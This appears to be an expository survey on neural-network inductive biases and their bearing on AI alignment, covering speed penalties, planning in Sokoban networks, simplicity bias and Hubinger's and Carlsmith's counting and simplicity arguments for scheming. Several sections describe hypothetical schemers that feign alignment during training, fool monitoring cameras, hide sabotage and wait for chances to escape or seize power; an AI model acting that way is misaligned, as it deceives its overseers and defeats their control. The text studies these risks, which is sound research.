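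In practice, the post suggests a hard limit on computation per action. Developers would start with a network that can do very few steps and raise the limit only until the network performs well. If any of the designs can do the task within the limit, the honest one can, because the others do the same work plus some extra. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* gives reasons to doubt that this would work on varied tasks. Training would have to restart or continue at each new limit, which is expensive, and a single increase in the limit could allow several designs at once.

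The same survey describes an argument by Paul Colognese for penalizing average computation instead of the maximum. If an easy input needs only a million steps, a maximum of a billion leaves 999 million for reasoning about deception. A penalty on the average discourages extra steps on every input.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argues that memory creates another difficulty because it can reduce the computation deception requires per episode. If the simple deceptive system could save its conclusion and reuse it in a million episodes, the two billion steps would average 2,000 per episode, plus the time to look the answer up. The anonymous post accepts this and recommends against giving systems memory that lasts between episodes.

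A commenter on the post argued that a capable system would need hardly any extra time to work out what the training process rewarded, since it would have to understand its surroundings anyway. The author replied that an honest system could use the same ability, storing the goal "find out what this environment rewards and do it" instead of a long proxy. But this reply weakens the proposed defence, because if finding out takes almost no extra time, the two designs receive nearly the same time penalty.

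All three designs keep their goals separate from a general search routine, and another commenter doubted that trained networks would do the same. The commenter also imagined an AI that learns to guard diamonds while cameras watch and later discovers it can fool the cameras. The author agreed that the argument does not cover this AI, because it is still pursuing what training rewarded. The argument also does not cover the agent that seeks red objects, which has no need to deceive anyone.

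A strong time penalty can also make a system less reliable. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to simulate bouncing balls. If the balls mostly hit their neighbours during training, the fastest successful model will check only for collisions between neighbours, and it will fail once the balls mix. A simpler model would check every pair. More varied training data would help. Hubinger still expects some extra preference for speed to improve safety, though it might reduce performance.

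### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

The strongest evidence that training can produce an internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the research studies DRC, a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three layers each run three times before every move. It learns by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

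Guez and colleagues suspected that the network planned, because it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a copy in 2024 and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. They then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the direction of each box's future moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

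A probe can detect information that the network does not use, so they also changed the activity to represent a different move. In the best case, where they could try all three alternative directions, a box moved as intended 82.5% of the time. The network also sometimes paced in circles before pushing a box, and its plan changed 60% faster while it paced than at other times. It had apparently learned to delay irreversible moves while it improved its plan.

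Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that the network planned by extending routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, working on several routes at once, and replacing routes that turned out to be blocked. They also designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and altered the network's activity to represent the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the network completed the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, where a box could take either route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when its plans could first be decoded reliably with probes.

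A network can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several whole or partial plans, estimating their results and selecting the best. In 2024, they could not find any representation in the network of how good each plan was. The network also did not benefit most from extra time on the levels where a standard search algorithm had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

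A later analysis of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes the network differently. It examines all 96 channels of the network's internal state, each a grid of numbers laid over the game board, and identifies 59 that store planned routes. For example, a high value on one square of a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. Erasing the route channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing the memory of a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

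The weights between these channels carry out the planning. Some extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads to a dead end. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

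This looks like search, since the network builds partial plans, discards bad ones and selects between the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call it an inner optimizer and regard the strength of each route as a learned measure of value. That measure does not match the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because it does not depend on the route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers made the network take the longer of two routes. Whether the network "explicitly represents" an objective, as the original definition requires, depends on how strictly we read those words.

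The mismatch is harmless, and none of the Sokoban experiments found a goal other than solving the puzzle or any attempt to deceive. The interventions changed only the routes the network took. The experiments also do not show why training produced a search. The compression argument suggests that a small network trained on varied levels would learn to search, and this network fits that description, but nobody compared it with networks that had more memory or were trained on less varied levels. The network's layout also suits the task, because each square of the board has its own place in it. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

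### Chess and language models

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead to future moves, though Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not investigate whether it could plan more generally. The evidence on language models is less direct. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from examples in their input by running a form of linear regression internally. This is a kind of optimization, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that it does not amount to acting in the world to achieve a goal.

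Many language models now write out their reasoning, and some propose an approach, notice a mistake and try another. This is a search in text, but it does not establish what objective the model uses to choose between approaches, or whether the model has a stable objective. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. To show that a language model is a misaligned inner optimizer, researchers would need evidence of its objective as well as its search, and a test in which that objective and the training objective favour different actions.

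## How far neural networks prefer simple functions, and in what sense

The compression argument for inner optimizers assumes that training has a simplicity bias, meaning that it favours compact solutions over longer ones that fit the data equally well. Large networks can fit their data without compact solutions. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the pictures in a standard image dataset, and networks learned the labels almost perfectly. The same networks could therefore have memorized the real labels, but when they trained on those, they also classified new pictures well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the networks still classified new pictures well when Zhang's team switched off the usual techniques for keeping networks simple.

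A learner therefore needs something other than the data to choose between the functions that fit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in that range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0 for 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits and gives 9. A learner that does better than chance here must have preferred some functions to others before it saw any data. This preference is called an inductive bias.

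Alignment arguments that borrow from Solomonoff induction need this preference to resemble a weighting by program length.

### Many weight settings give the same function

Each setting of a network's weights produces one function from inputs to outputs. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

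A tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, with both weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The product of the weights is within 0.01 of 0 for about 5.6% of settings, because the product is small whenever either weight is small. It is within 0.01 of 0.5 for only about 0.7% of settings. The function that always returns 0 therefore takes up about eight times as much of the weight space as the function that halves its input. Similarly, if the rest of a larger network doesn't use a unit's output, the weights leading into that unit can have any value, so a function that needs only a few units leaves most of the weights free.

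Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. In 2019 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that, approximately,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is a measure of the function's complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. Anyone who knows the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights can, in principle, list every function with its probability. A standard code can then identify a function of probability P(f) in about −log₂ P(f) bits, so a function with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits. The function's Kolmogorov complexity is at most this length plus the length of a description of the architecture and weight distribution, so a complex function can't be very probable.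 The bound sets only a maximum probability, so a particular simple function may still be rare. It also holds for any map with a short description, not just neural networks.

### Random networks and Boolean functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias toward simple functions explains why networks generalize. Earlier studies had found the bias but could not vary it much, so some other property of the networks might have made them generalize.

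The experiment used Boolean functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 output bits describes each function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. The experiment measured a function's complexity by running its list through a Lempel-Ziv method, which compresses a string by finding pieces that repeat. It then drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units.

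In networks with tanh units, the bias toward simple functions depended on the standard deviation of the random weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K). With a standard deviation of 8, the network entered a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias was weaker. In networks with ReLU units, which are more common, the standard deviation made almost no difference, and the bias was close to that of the tanh network with a standard deviation of 1.

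Mingard and colleagues trained both tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the chaotic one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The network with the stronger bias usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one.

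The chaotic network still strongly preferred simple functions, and its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This preference was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with a complexity of 100 bits have about 1,000 times the total probability of those with 50 bits. A moderate weakening of the bias can therefore make a complex result much more likely, and counting functions without weighting them by probability is misleading about what training will find.

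Changing the spread of the weights could affect training in other ways. However, Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to combine the probabilities from random weights with the training data. This calculation predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, which supports their explanation, at least for functions this small.

### How much training adds

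If random weights already tend to produce functions that generalize, training may matter little. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that most of the weight settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, generalize well. If so, a network picked at random from the settings that fit the data should do about as well as a trained one.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two tests that gave opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until they found networks that made no training errors. On two-class tasks with at most 32 training examples, these networks generalized worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. Yang and colleagues (2026) used techniques from molecular dynamics to study larger datasets. In many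 of their models, typical weights that fit the data generalized at least as well as carefully trained ones, although in one example this did not hold for sufficiently wide networks.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They could not test this by drawing random networks, because a network that guesses among ten classes labels 30 pictures correctly about once in 10^30 attempts. Instead they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, on networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1. It estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy:

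1. It sorts networks into bins by training and test accuracy, and starts with the same estimate for the size of every bin.
2. It flips a few of the current network's weights, usually between three and nine.
3. It moves to the new network with a probability equal to the old bin's estimated size divided by the new bin's, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
4. It raises the estimate for whichever bin it is now in.
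5. Once it has visited all the bins about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller increases.

The algorithm soon gives high estimates to the common bins, which pushes it towards rare ones, such as the bin for networks that make no training errors. The longest run took 645 hours.

Pakman and colleagues compared networks trained by gradient descent with the typical network that fits the training data perfectly. The table shows how many percentage points higher the trained networks' test accuracy was on MNIST (pictures of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

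| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead shrank as the data grew, except for the deeper network on MNIST between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. They caution that their moderate-sized networks with two-valued weights differ from typical networks, and that they did not aim to model large-scale training.

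The trend is also less clear than it looks in the table, because a gap in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST, the typical random base network made about 1.7 times as many test errors as the trained one with 30 examples, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. With 600 examples, trained networks were still more accurate in every case. The architecture clearly supplies a large part of the bias, but training still contributed substantially in these experiments, and an argument based only on the volume of weight space leaves that out.

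Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Suppose a learner draws random networks until one fits the data, and each draw has probability p of computing the target function. If no other function fits first, the learner finds the target after about 1/p draws on average. It therefore behaves as if it were choosing from only about 1/p functions, and the number of examples it needs grows with −log p. The same quantity bounds the regret of a Bayesian mixture. But −log p equals program length only if the probability of a function falls as 2^(−length).

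### Small weights and short programs

Lempel-Ziv complexity can differ greatly from program length. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, but their Lempel-Ziv complexity is about as high as that of random digits, because the method detects almost no repetition in them. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore can't be used to identify the hypotheses that matter most in the malign prior argument, which are short programs that do a great deal of computation.

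A more direct link to program length comes from the size of a network's weights. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and often improves generalization. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain type of network,

(minimum of the sum of |w|^p over all weights w) / δ^p ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The minimum is over all networks of this type that compute the function f, and p is any fixed number from 1 upwards. With p = 2, the sum is the total of the squared weights. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. The theorem makes these assumptions:

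- The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of attention and feedforward layers repeatedly until it produces a signal to stop.
- Its memory grows by one position at each step, and it can run for any number of steps.
- Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies within a fixed range.
- The network's intermediate calculations use exact fractions, and each attention head reads only the position with the highest score, or an average if several tie.
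- f has a definite output for every input, and some program computes it.

The proof first turns a network with k nonzero weights into a program that lists them. The position of each weight takes about log₂ k bits and its value takes only a few, so the program has roughly k·log₂ k bits. The proof then stores a program in a network by choosing which weights are nonzero. The position of each nonzero weight alone encodes nearly log₂ k bits, and a small fixed circuit reads and runs the program. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side of the formula, so minimizing the weights means using as few nonzero weights as possible.

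The two sides may be far apart for programs of realistic length. For a program of about a million bits, the right-hand side is about 52,000, but the construction in the proof would use nearly 390,000 nonzero weights to store the program, because terms that vanish in the limit are still large at this length.

Musat also shows that if the strength of weight decay suits the complexity of the task, the globally optimal solution compresses the data almost as well as the best explanation under the Solomonoff prior. The theorem applies only to that solution and does not show that training finds it.

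The result also doesn't extend easily from the single best network to a prior over all networks. Musat considers looped networks of increasing size with independent random weights. If the average number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it approaches a finite number, almost no network ever produces any output. The Solomonoff prior, by contrast, gives every working program a fixed, nonzero probability. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still produce a reasonable prior over programs.

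Most networks are not looped in this way. For ordinary feedforward networks, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest weights that can approximate a function to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that does so. Circuit size measures total computation rather than program length. If small weights correspond to small circuits, the simplicity bias of these networks favors functions that need less computation.

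### Singular learning theory

Another approach, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures the volume of the region of weights whose loss is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. If a model has d weights and each affects the predictions independently, λ is d/2, but it is smaller if the weights can change in some directions without affecting the predictions.

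If two solutions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, which leaves more freedom in the weights. The odds in its favour grow roughly as n to the power of the difference between the coefficients, where n is the number of examples. With coefficients of 10 and 12, the odds are about a million to one after 1,000 examples. This happens even if the prior has no explicit preference for simple functions.

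The learning coefficient depends on the shape of the loss near a solution, and does not directly measure program length. Lucius Bushnaq's 2025 post *From SLT to AIT*, which also analysed cut-off induction, connects the two subjects. The connection rests on dominance. Suppose a fraction v of the weight space, measured by the prior, makes the network predict as well as program P. Then, on any data,

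total log loss of the Bayesian learner ≤ total log loss of P + log₂(1/v).

If a network can store programs in its weights and run them, storing each bit of a program requires setting only a limited number of weights to a limited precision. So log₂(1/v) grows at most in proportion to the program's length, plus a constant for the part of the network that runs the program. For example, if each bit of the program adds 10 bits to log₂(1/v), a 1,000-bit program adds 10,000 bits on top of the constant.

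This bound guarantees short programs a minimum volume of weight space, while the bound from the parameter-function map limits how much complex functions can have. Together they support a rough link between volume and program length, but the range between the minimum and the maximum is wide. The link might be off by thousands of bits, so it can't support an argument that depends on one hypothesis being 10 bits shorter than another. The lower bound also applies only to programs that the network has enough time and memory to run, and to Bayesian learning rather than SGD.

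### How the preferred function changes with more data

Bayesian reasoning suggests that a simplicity bias should trade off against fit, so the function a network learns should depend on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest total description of the labels. With N examples, the learner should choose the model that minimizes

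bits to describe the model + N × (average extra bits per label that the model's errors cost).

Suppose a crude model takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.1 bits more than necessary to encode each label, while an accurate model takes 1,100 bits to describe and uses no extra bits on the labels. The crude model gives the shorter total description of model and labels until there are 10,000 examples, after which the accurate model does.

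Marty and colleagues tested this by having networks tell small handwritten digits from large ones. A network could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a small watermark at the edge of the picture. Colour was usually a good clue, and using the watermarks required memorizing many arbitrary patterns. When the choice was between colour and shape, networks relied on colour while data were scarce and switched to shape with more data. When it was between shape and watermarks, they relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to watermarks with more. Over many variations of the task, the number of examples at which networks switched correlated with the predicted number at 0.976.

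More data therefore helped in the first case but hurt in the second, because the watermarks depended on where a picture came from and would mislead the network on pictures from a new source. The network's simplicity bias had protected it only while the watermarks were too hard to learn.

Marty and colleagues estimated a model's description length from how quickly networks learn, rather than from program length. They trained networks on a version of the data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the network had learned to use it. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. This makes the high correlation less surprising, since they used the learning speed of one set of networks to predict the behaviour of another. The result still supports the idea of a trade-off between complexity and fit. It also suggests that earlier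 training changes what is simple, because a network that has already learned to recognize shapes needs fewer examples to use them. Marty and colleagues note that their theory predicts sudden switches between features, whereas real networks change gradually and may use several features at once.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Finzi and colleagues, also defines structure relative to a learner with limited computation. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. What the model can't predict counts as randomness.

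A cipher's output shows how epiplexity differs from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program that contains the secret key can print the output, but an observer who can't break the cipher will find almost no structure in it to learn. Epiplexity can also explain why networks benefit from artificial data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes this benefit as a conflict with classical information theory, in which a deterministic calculation creates no new information. An observer who can't work out the results of a calculation in advance may still learn useful patterns from seeing them.

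Epiplexity seems to describe a trained network's situation better than Kolmogorov complexity does, but it offers less support for alignment arguments because it measures how much structure a learner extracts, not which structure or whether it is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee good performance on data unlike the training data.

### Whether the comparison with Solomonoff induction helps

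Some researchers go further and describe trained networks as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei offer a proof for language models in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). They construct a program that contains the model's weights, a compressed version of some text, a count of decoding steps and a random seed. The program reconstructs the text and then continues it. A model with a lower loss compresses the text better, so the program is shorter and has more weight in the Solomonoff prior.

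The proof doesn't show that training prefers short programs, because it leaves the model's weights out of the program's length. It builds the trained weights into the universal machine, which for a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each leaves out more than a trillion bits. The same proof would work for any computable predictor, including one that uses only letter frequencies. It does show that better prediction gives better compression.

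Sterkenburg raises a similar objection to interpreting the results of Mingard and colleagues in terms of Solomonoff induction. He finds it interesting, and possibly significant, that random networks favour functions that a popular compression method can shorten and that this matches real data, but writes that treating the measured prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". One reason is that the Solomonoff prior's guarantees depend on its dominance, which no computable learner has. Another is that we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity. If we give each function a code of about −log₂ P(f) bits, the most probable functions have the shortest codes by definition, so even the chaotic network's prior counts as a perfect preference for simple functions.

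The experiment is still informative despite that last point. Mingard and colleagues used a measure of complexity that came from data compression, not from the network, so they could have found no relationship. They report that other measures give similar results. Sterkenburg's objection applies to the next step, from a preference for functions that compress well under one method to a preference for short programs in general. Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds of data suit a network's bias and which do not.

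Ebtekar and colleagues defend the comparison. They argue that experience can't justify an inductive bias, because learning from past problems how to approach new ones is itself a learning problem that needs its own bias. They accept that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, and propose accessibility instead. A method is accessible if someone can specify it briefly using the information they already have. For example, anyone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify its long text by its title. They define Solomonoff induction relative to this background information and prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it already contains additional information about the data.

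This is a good reason to take existing knowledge into account when we choose a universal machine. But it is mainly an argument about which predictions are best with unlimited computation. To use it to predict a network's behaviour, we would have to know what information the training process can access and show that training uses it well. Ebtekar and colleagues believe that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

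Sterkenburg and colleagues find a related gap in explanations of why networks generalize. In classical statistical learning theory, a model class is simple if it cannot fit arbitrary data. A theorem guarantees that models from such a class will probably do about as well on new data as they did in training. The individual models don't have to be simple, so a list of 1,000 intricate functions has the same guarantee as a list of 1,000 straight lines. Explanations for neural networks instead appeal to the simplicity of the function that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

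Musat bounds errors using the size of an individual network's weights, but the bound is useful only if there are more examples than bits in the network's description. With 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size, the description takes about 780,000 bits, so even if the network fits 60,000 examples perfectly, the bound doesn't rule out its getting every new one wrong. Bounds based on compression can be much tighter when a network's weights compress well, but Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that these bounds then depend on the data having the right kind of structure.

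That structure may differ between tasks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables. Networks may therefore succeed on images only because images suit their particular bias, so this success doesn't establish that they have a general preference for short programs.

### Which properties of the ideal networks share

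An ordinary feedforward network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it excludes slow programs, as cut-off induction does. The link between small weights and small circuits suggests that, even within this limit, networks favor functions that need less computation. If a network can loop or write out intermediate reasoning, it can take extra steps without extra weights, so a short procedure that runs for a long time can be simple for it. Musat cites proofs that transformers with constant-precision weights can run any program if they have unlimited space to write intermediate text. Arguments that depend on short, slow programs therefore apply better to reasoning models than to a single pass through a network, but only up to the number of steps that developers allow, which is far too few to simulate a universe.

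Realizability holds in some of the experiments only because the tasks are so small. Mingard and colleagues used a network large enough to represent every function on seven bits. No network can do the same for the real world, because the world contains the network itself.

Networks favour simple functions by several measures, but researchers have not found a single measure that applies to every network. For the tanh networks, changing the spread of the initial weights alone changed which functions training found. Earlier training also changes which features are easy to learn. If two networks can imitate each other, there is a limit to how far their priors can differ, as with universal machines, but that limit may be much larger than the differences that alignment arguments depend on.

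The evidence for convergence covers only the kind of data used in training. Marty and colleagues found that more data pushes a network towards the features that best predict the training labels. If two features agree on every training example, as "door" and "red" did for the agent in the maze, more examples of the same kind can't separate them. The network's inductive bias then determines which one it learns, and a measure of complexity chosen for digits or Boolean functions may not predict which.

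None of these studies tested whether networks have Cartesian hypotheses. A language model can predict text from earlier text without locating itself in a simulated world. The simulators' advantage in the malign prior argument would exist in a trained network only if the network represented explicit hypotheses about where its inputs come from and its simplicity bias penalized longer instructions for locating those inputs.

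## Simplicity and counting arguments for scheming

A model with the goals its developers intended and a model that only pretends to have them may behave identically throughout training. The network's inductive bias then determines which one training produces, as with the maze agent that could learn either "door" or "red". There are two well-known arguments that this bias favours the pretender. One is based on the number of goals a model could have, and the other on how complex those goals are.

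The pretender is a schemer. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is a model in training. It must have a goal that reaches beyond the episode, the period whose results training directly pushes it to care about, such as collecting gold coins over all time rather than only in the current game. And it must earn reward as part of a plan to gain power, usually because it expects good performance to protect its goal from further training. Carlsmith thinks systems that act in the real world will probably meet the first requirement but is much less sure about the other two.

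### Counting the goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

Evan Hubinger applied this form to scheming in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes training so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands what the developers want can do well. He compares the models that pass to people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but follows it because he is afraid of hell. There is essentially one way to be Jesus and a few ways to be Luther, who could have used a different copy or reading of the text. But a Pascal can care about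 anything, as long as he cares about it in the long term, so there are far more possible Pascals.

Carlsmith sets out the strict version of the argument in four steps:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
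4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not accept the move from the third step to the fourth. It would be sound if training were equally likely to produce each successful model, but training may be more likely to produce one kind than another. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories build cars. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't infer that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican.

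A large ratio may also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

Carlsmith finds a weaker version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument: many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have reason to think that training avoids it. By contrast, we can mostly ignore the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, since few goals fit that description. Carlsmith admits that this version of the argument is informal and unprincipled.

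### Why a count needs weights

Suppose that one intended function takes 500 bits to describe, that 2^20 scheming functions (about a million) do equally well in training, and that each function has weight 2^(−length), as in the Solomonoff prior.

| Length of each scheming function | Weight of the intended function | Total weight of the scheming functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 bits | 2^(−500) | 2^20 × 2^(−530) = 2^(−510) | Intended function ahead by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1 |
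| 515 bits | 2^(−500) | 2^20 × 2^(−515) = 2^(−495) | Schemers ahead by 2^5, or 32 to 1 |

Both rows have the same count, but a difference of 15 bits reverses the result. A million possible goals offset a difference of only 20 bits.

The result also depends on how steeply weight falls with length. If the weight were 2^(−length/2), the intended function would have weight 2^(−250) and the 530-bit schemers would have a combined weight of 2^(−245), so the schemers would outweigh it by 32 to 1. To get a probability from a count, we also need the lengths of the functions and the strength of the bias, and nobody has measured either for schemers.

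### The argument from simpler goals

In his second argument, Hubinger tries to work out the lengths of the different models. He treats a model as a combination of a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Every successful model needs roughly the same world model and the same ability to search, so the difference in length comes from the objective. A model like Jesus stores the whole training objective. One like Luther stores instructions for finding it that are accurate enough to work in every training situation. A schemer, like the simple deceptive design in the argument about speed penalties, stores only a simple long-term goal and works out what behavior training rewards.

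As developers train models on more complicated objectives, aligned models need longer descriptions but schemers do not. Hubinger therefore expects schemers to eventually have the shorter descriptions. The argument is weaker for simple objectives. Hubinger guesses that a language model trained only to predict text will not scheme, partly because "predict the text" is a simple goal.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but doubts that this saves many parameters. He considers a language model with about a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, so a model without the concept of honesty would save about a millionth of its parameters. Even that overstates the schemer's saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty if training rewards it.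 An aligned model needs extra parameters only to use the concept as its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them, so at one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters.

How much a saving of 50 parameters or bits matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If training favours simple goals because they free up parameters for earning more reward, then saving 50 parameters out of a trillion makes almost no difference. But if training favours simple functions even when simplicity doesn't increase reward, and halves a function's weight for each extra bit, then a 50-bit saving gives the simpler function odds of about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith finds the first reason more convincing. The experiments with random networks support a bias of the second kind, but they don't show how much one extra bit reduces a goal's weight in a large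 language model.

The simplicity argument also implies, oddly, that a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if training finds the simplest long-term goal whatever route it takes. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Concepts that come up often in training may be simpler to use as goals, but that would also favour the intended goal and the reward, which come up most often. A schemer also has less reason to scheme if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, because behaving well won't protect its own goal.

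### The cost of the extra reasoning

A schemer has to do some thinking that other models can skip. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take power. If it sabotages anything in the meantime, it must also hide that.

Carlsmith thinks the first task is probably easy, and a model could store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. The second looks harder if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into revealing such plans. This reasoning may need parameters as well as time, in which case the schemer might not be the simpler model overall.

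Carlsmith guesses that these disadvantages outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal, so a direct comparison of finished models favours the ones that do not scheme. He is more worried about the path training takes. Training changes a model in small steps, and at some point the model starts to understand its situation while its goal is still imperfect. Long-term goals that lead to scheming are so common that one of them may be the closest goal to the model's current one that earns full reward. Training might then settle on it. The number of such goals still matters in this version of the argument, because it makes a nearby one more likely.

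Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will help much. Developers build larger models because extra computation improves performance, so they are unlikely to penalize it heavily. As evidence, Hubinger cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the models only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. Hubinger infers that real data suit a preference for simplicity, not speed. But larger models have more parameters as well as more computation, so the experiment counts equally against a preference for few parameters, which is one thing "simplicity" could mean here.

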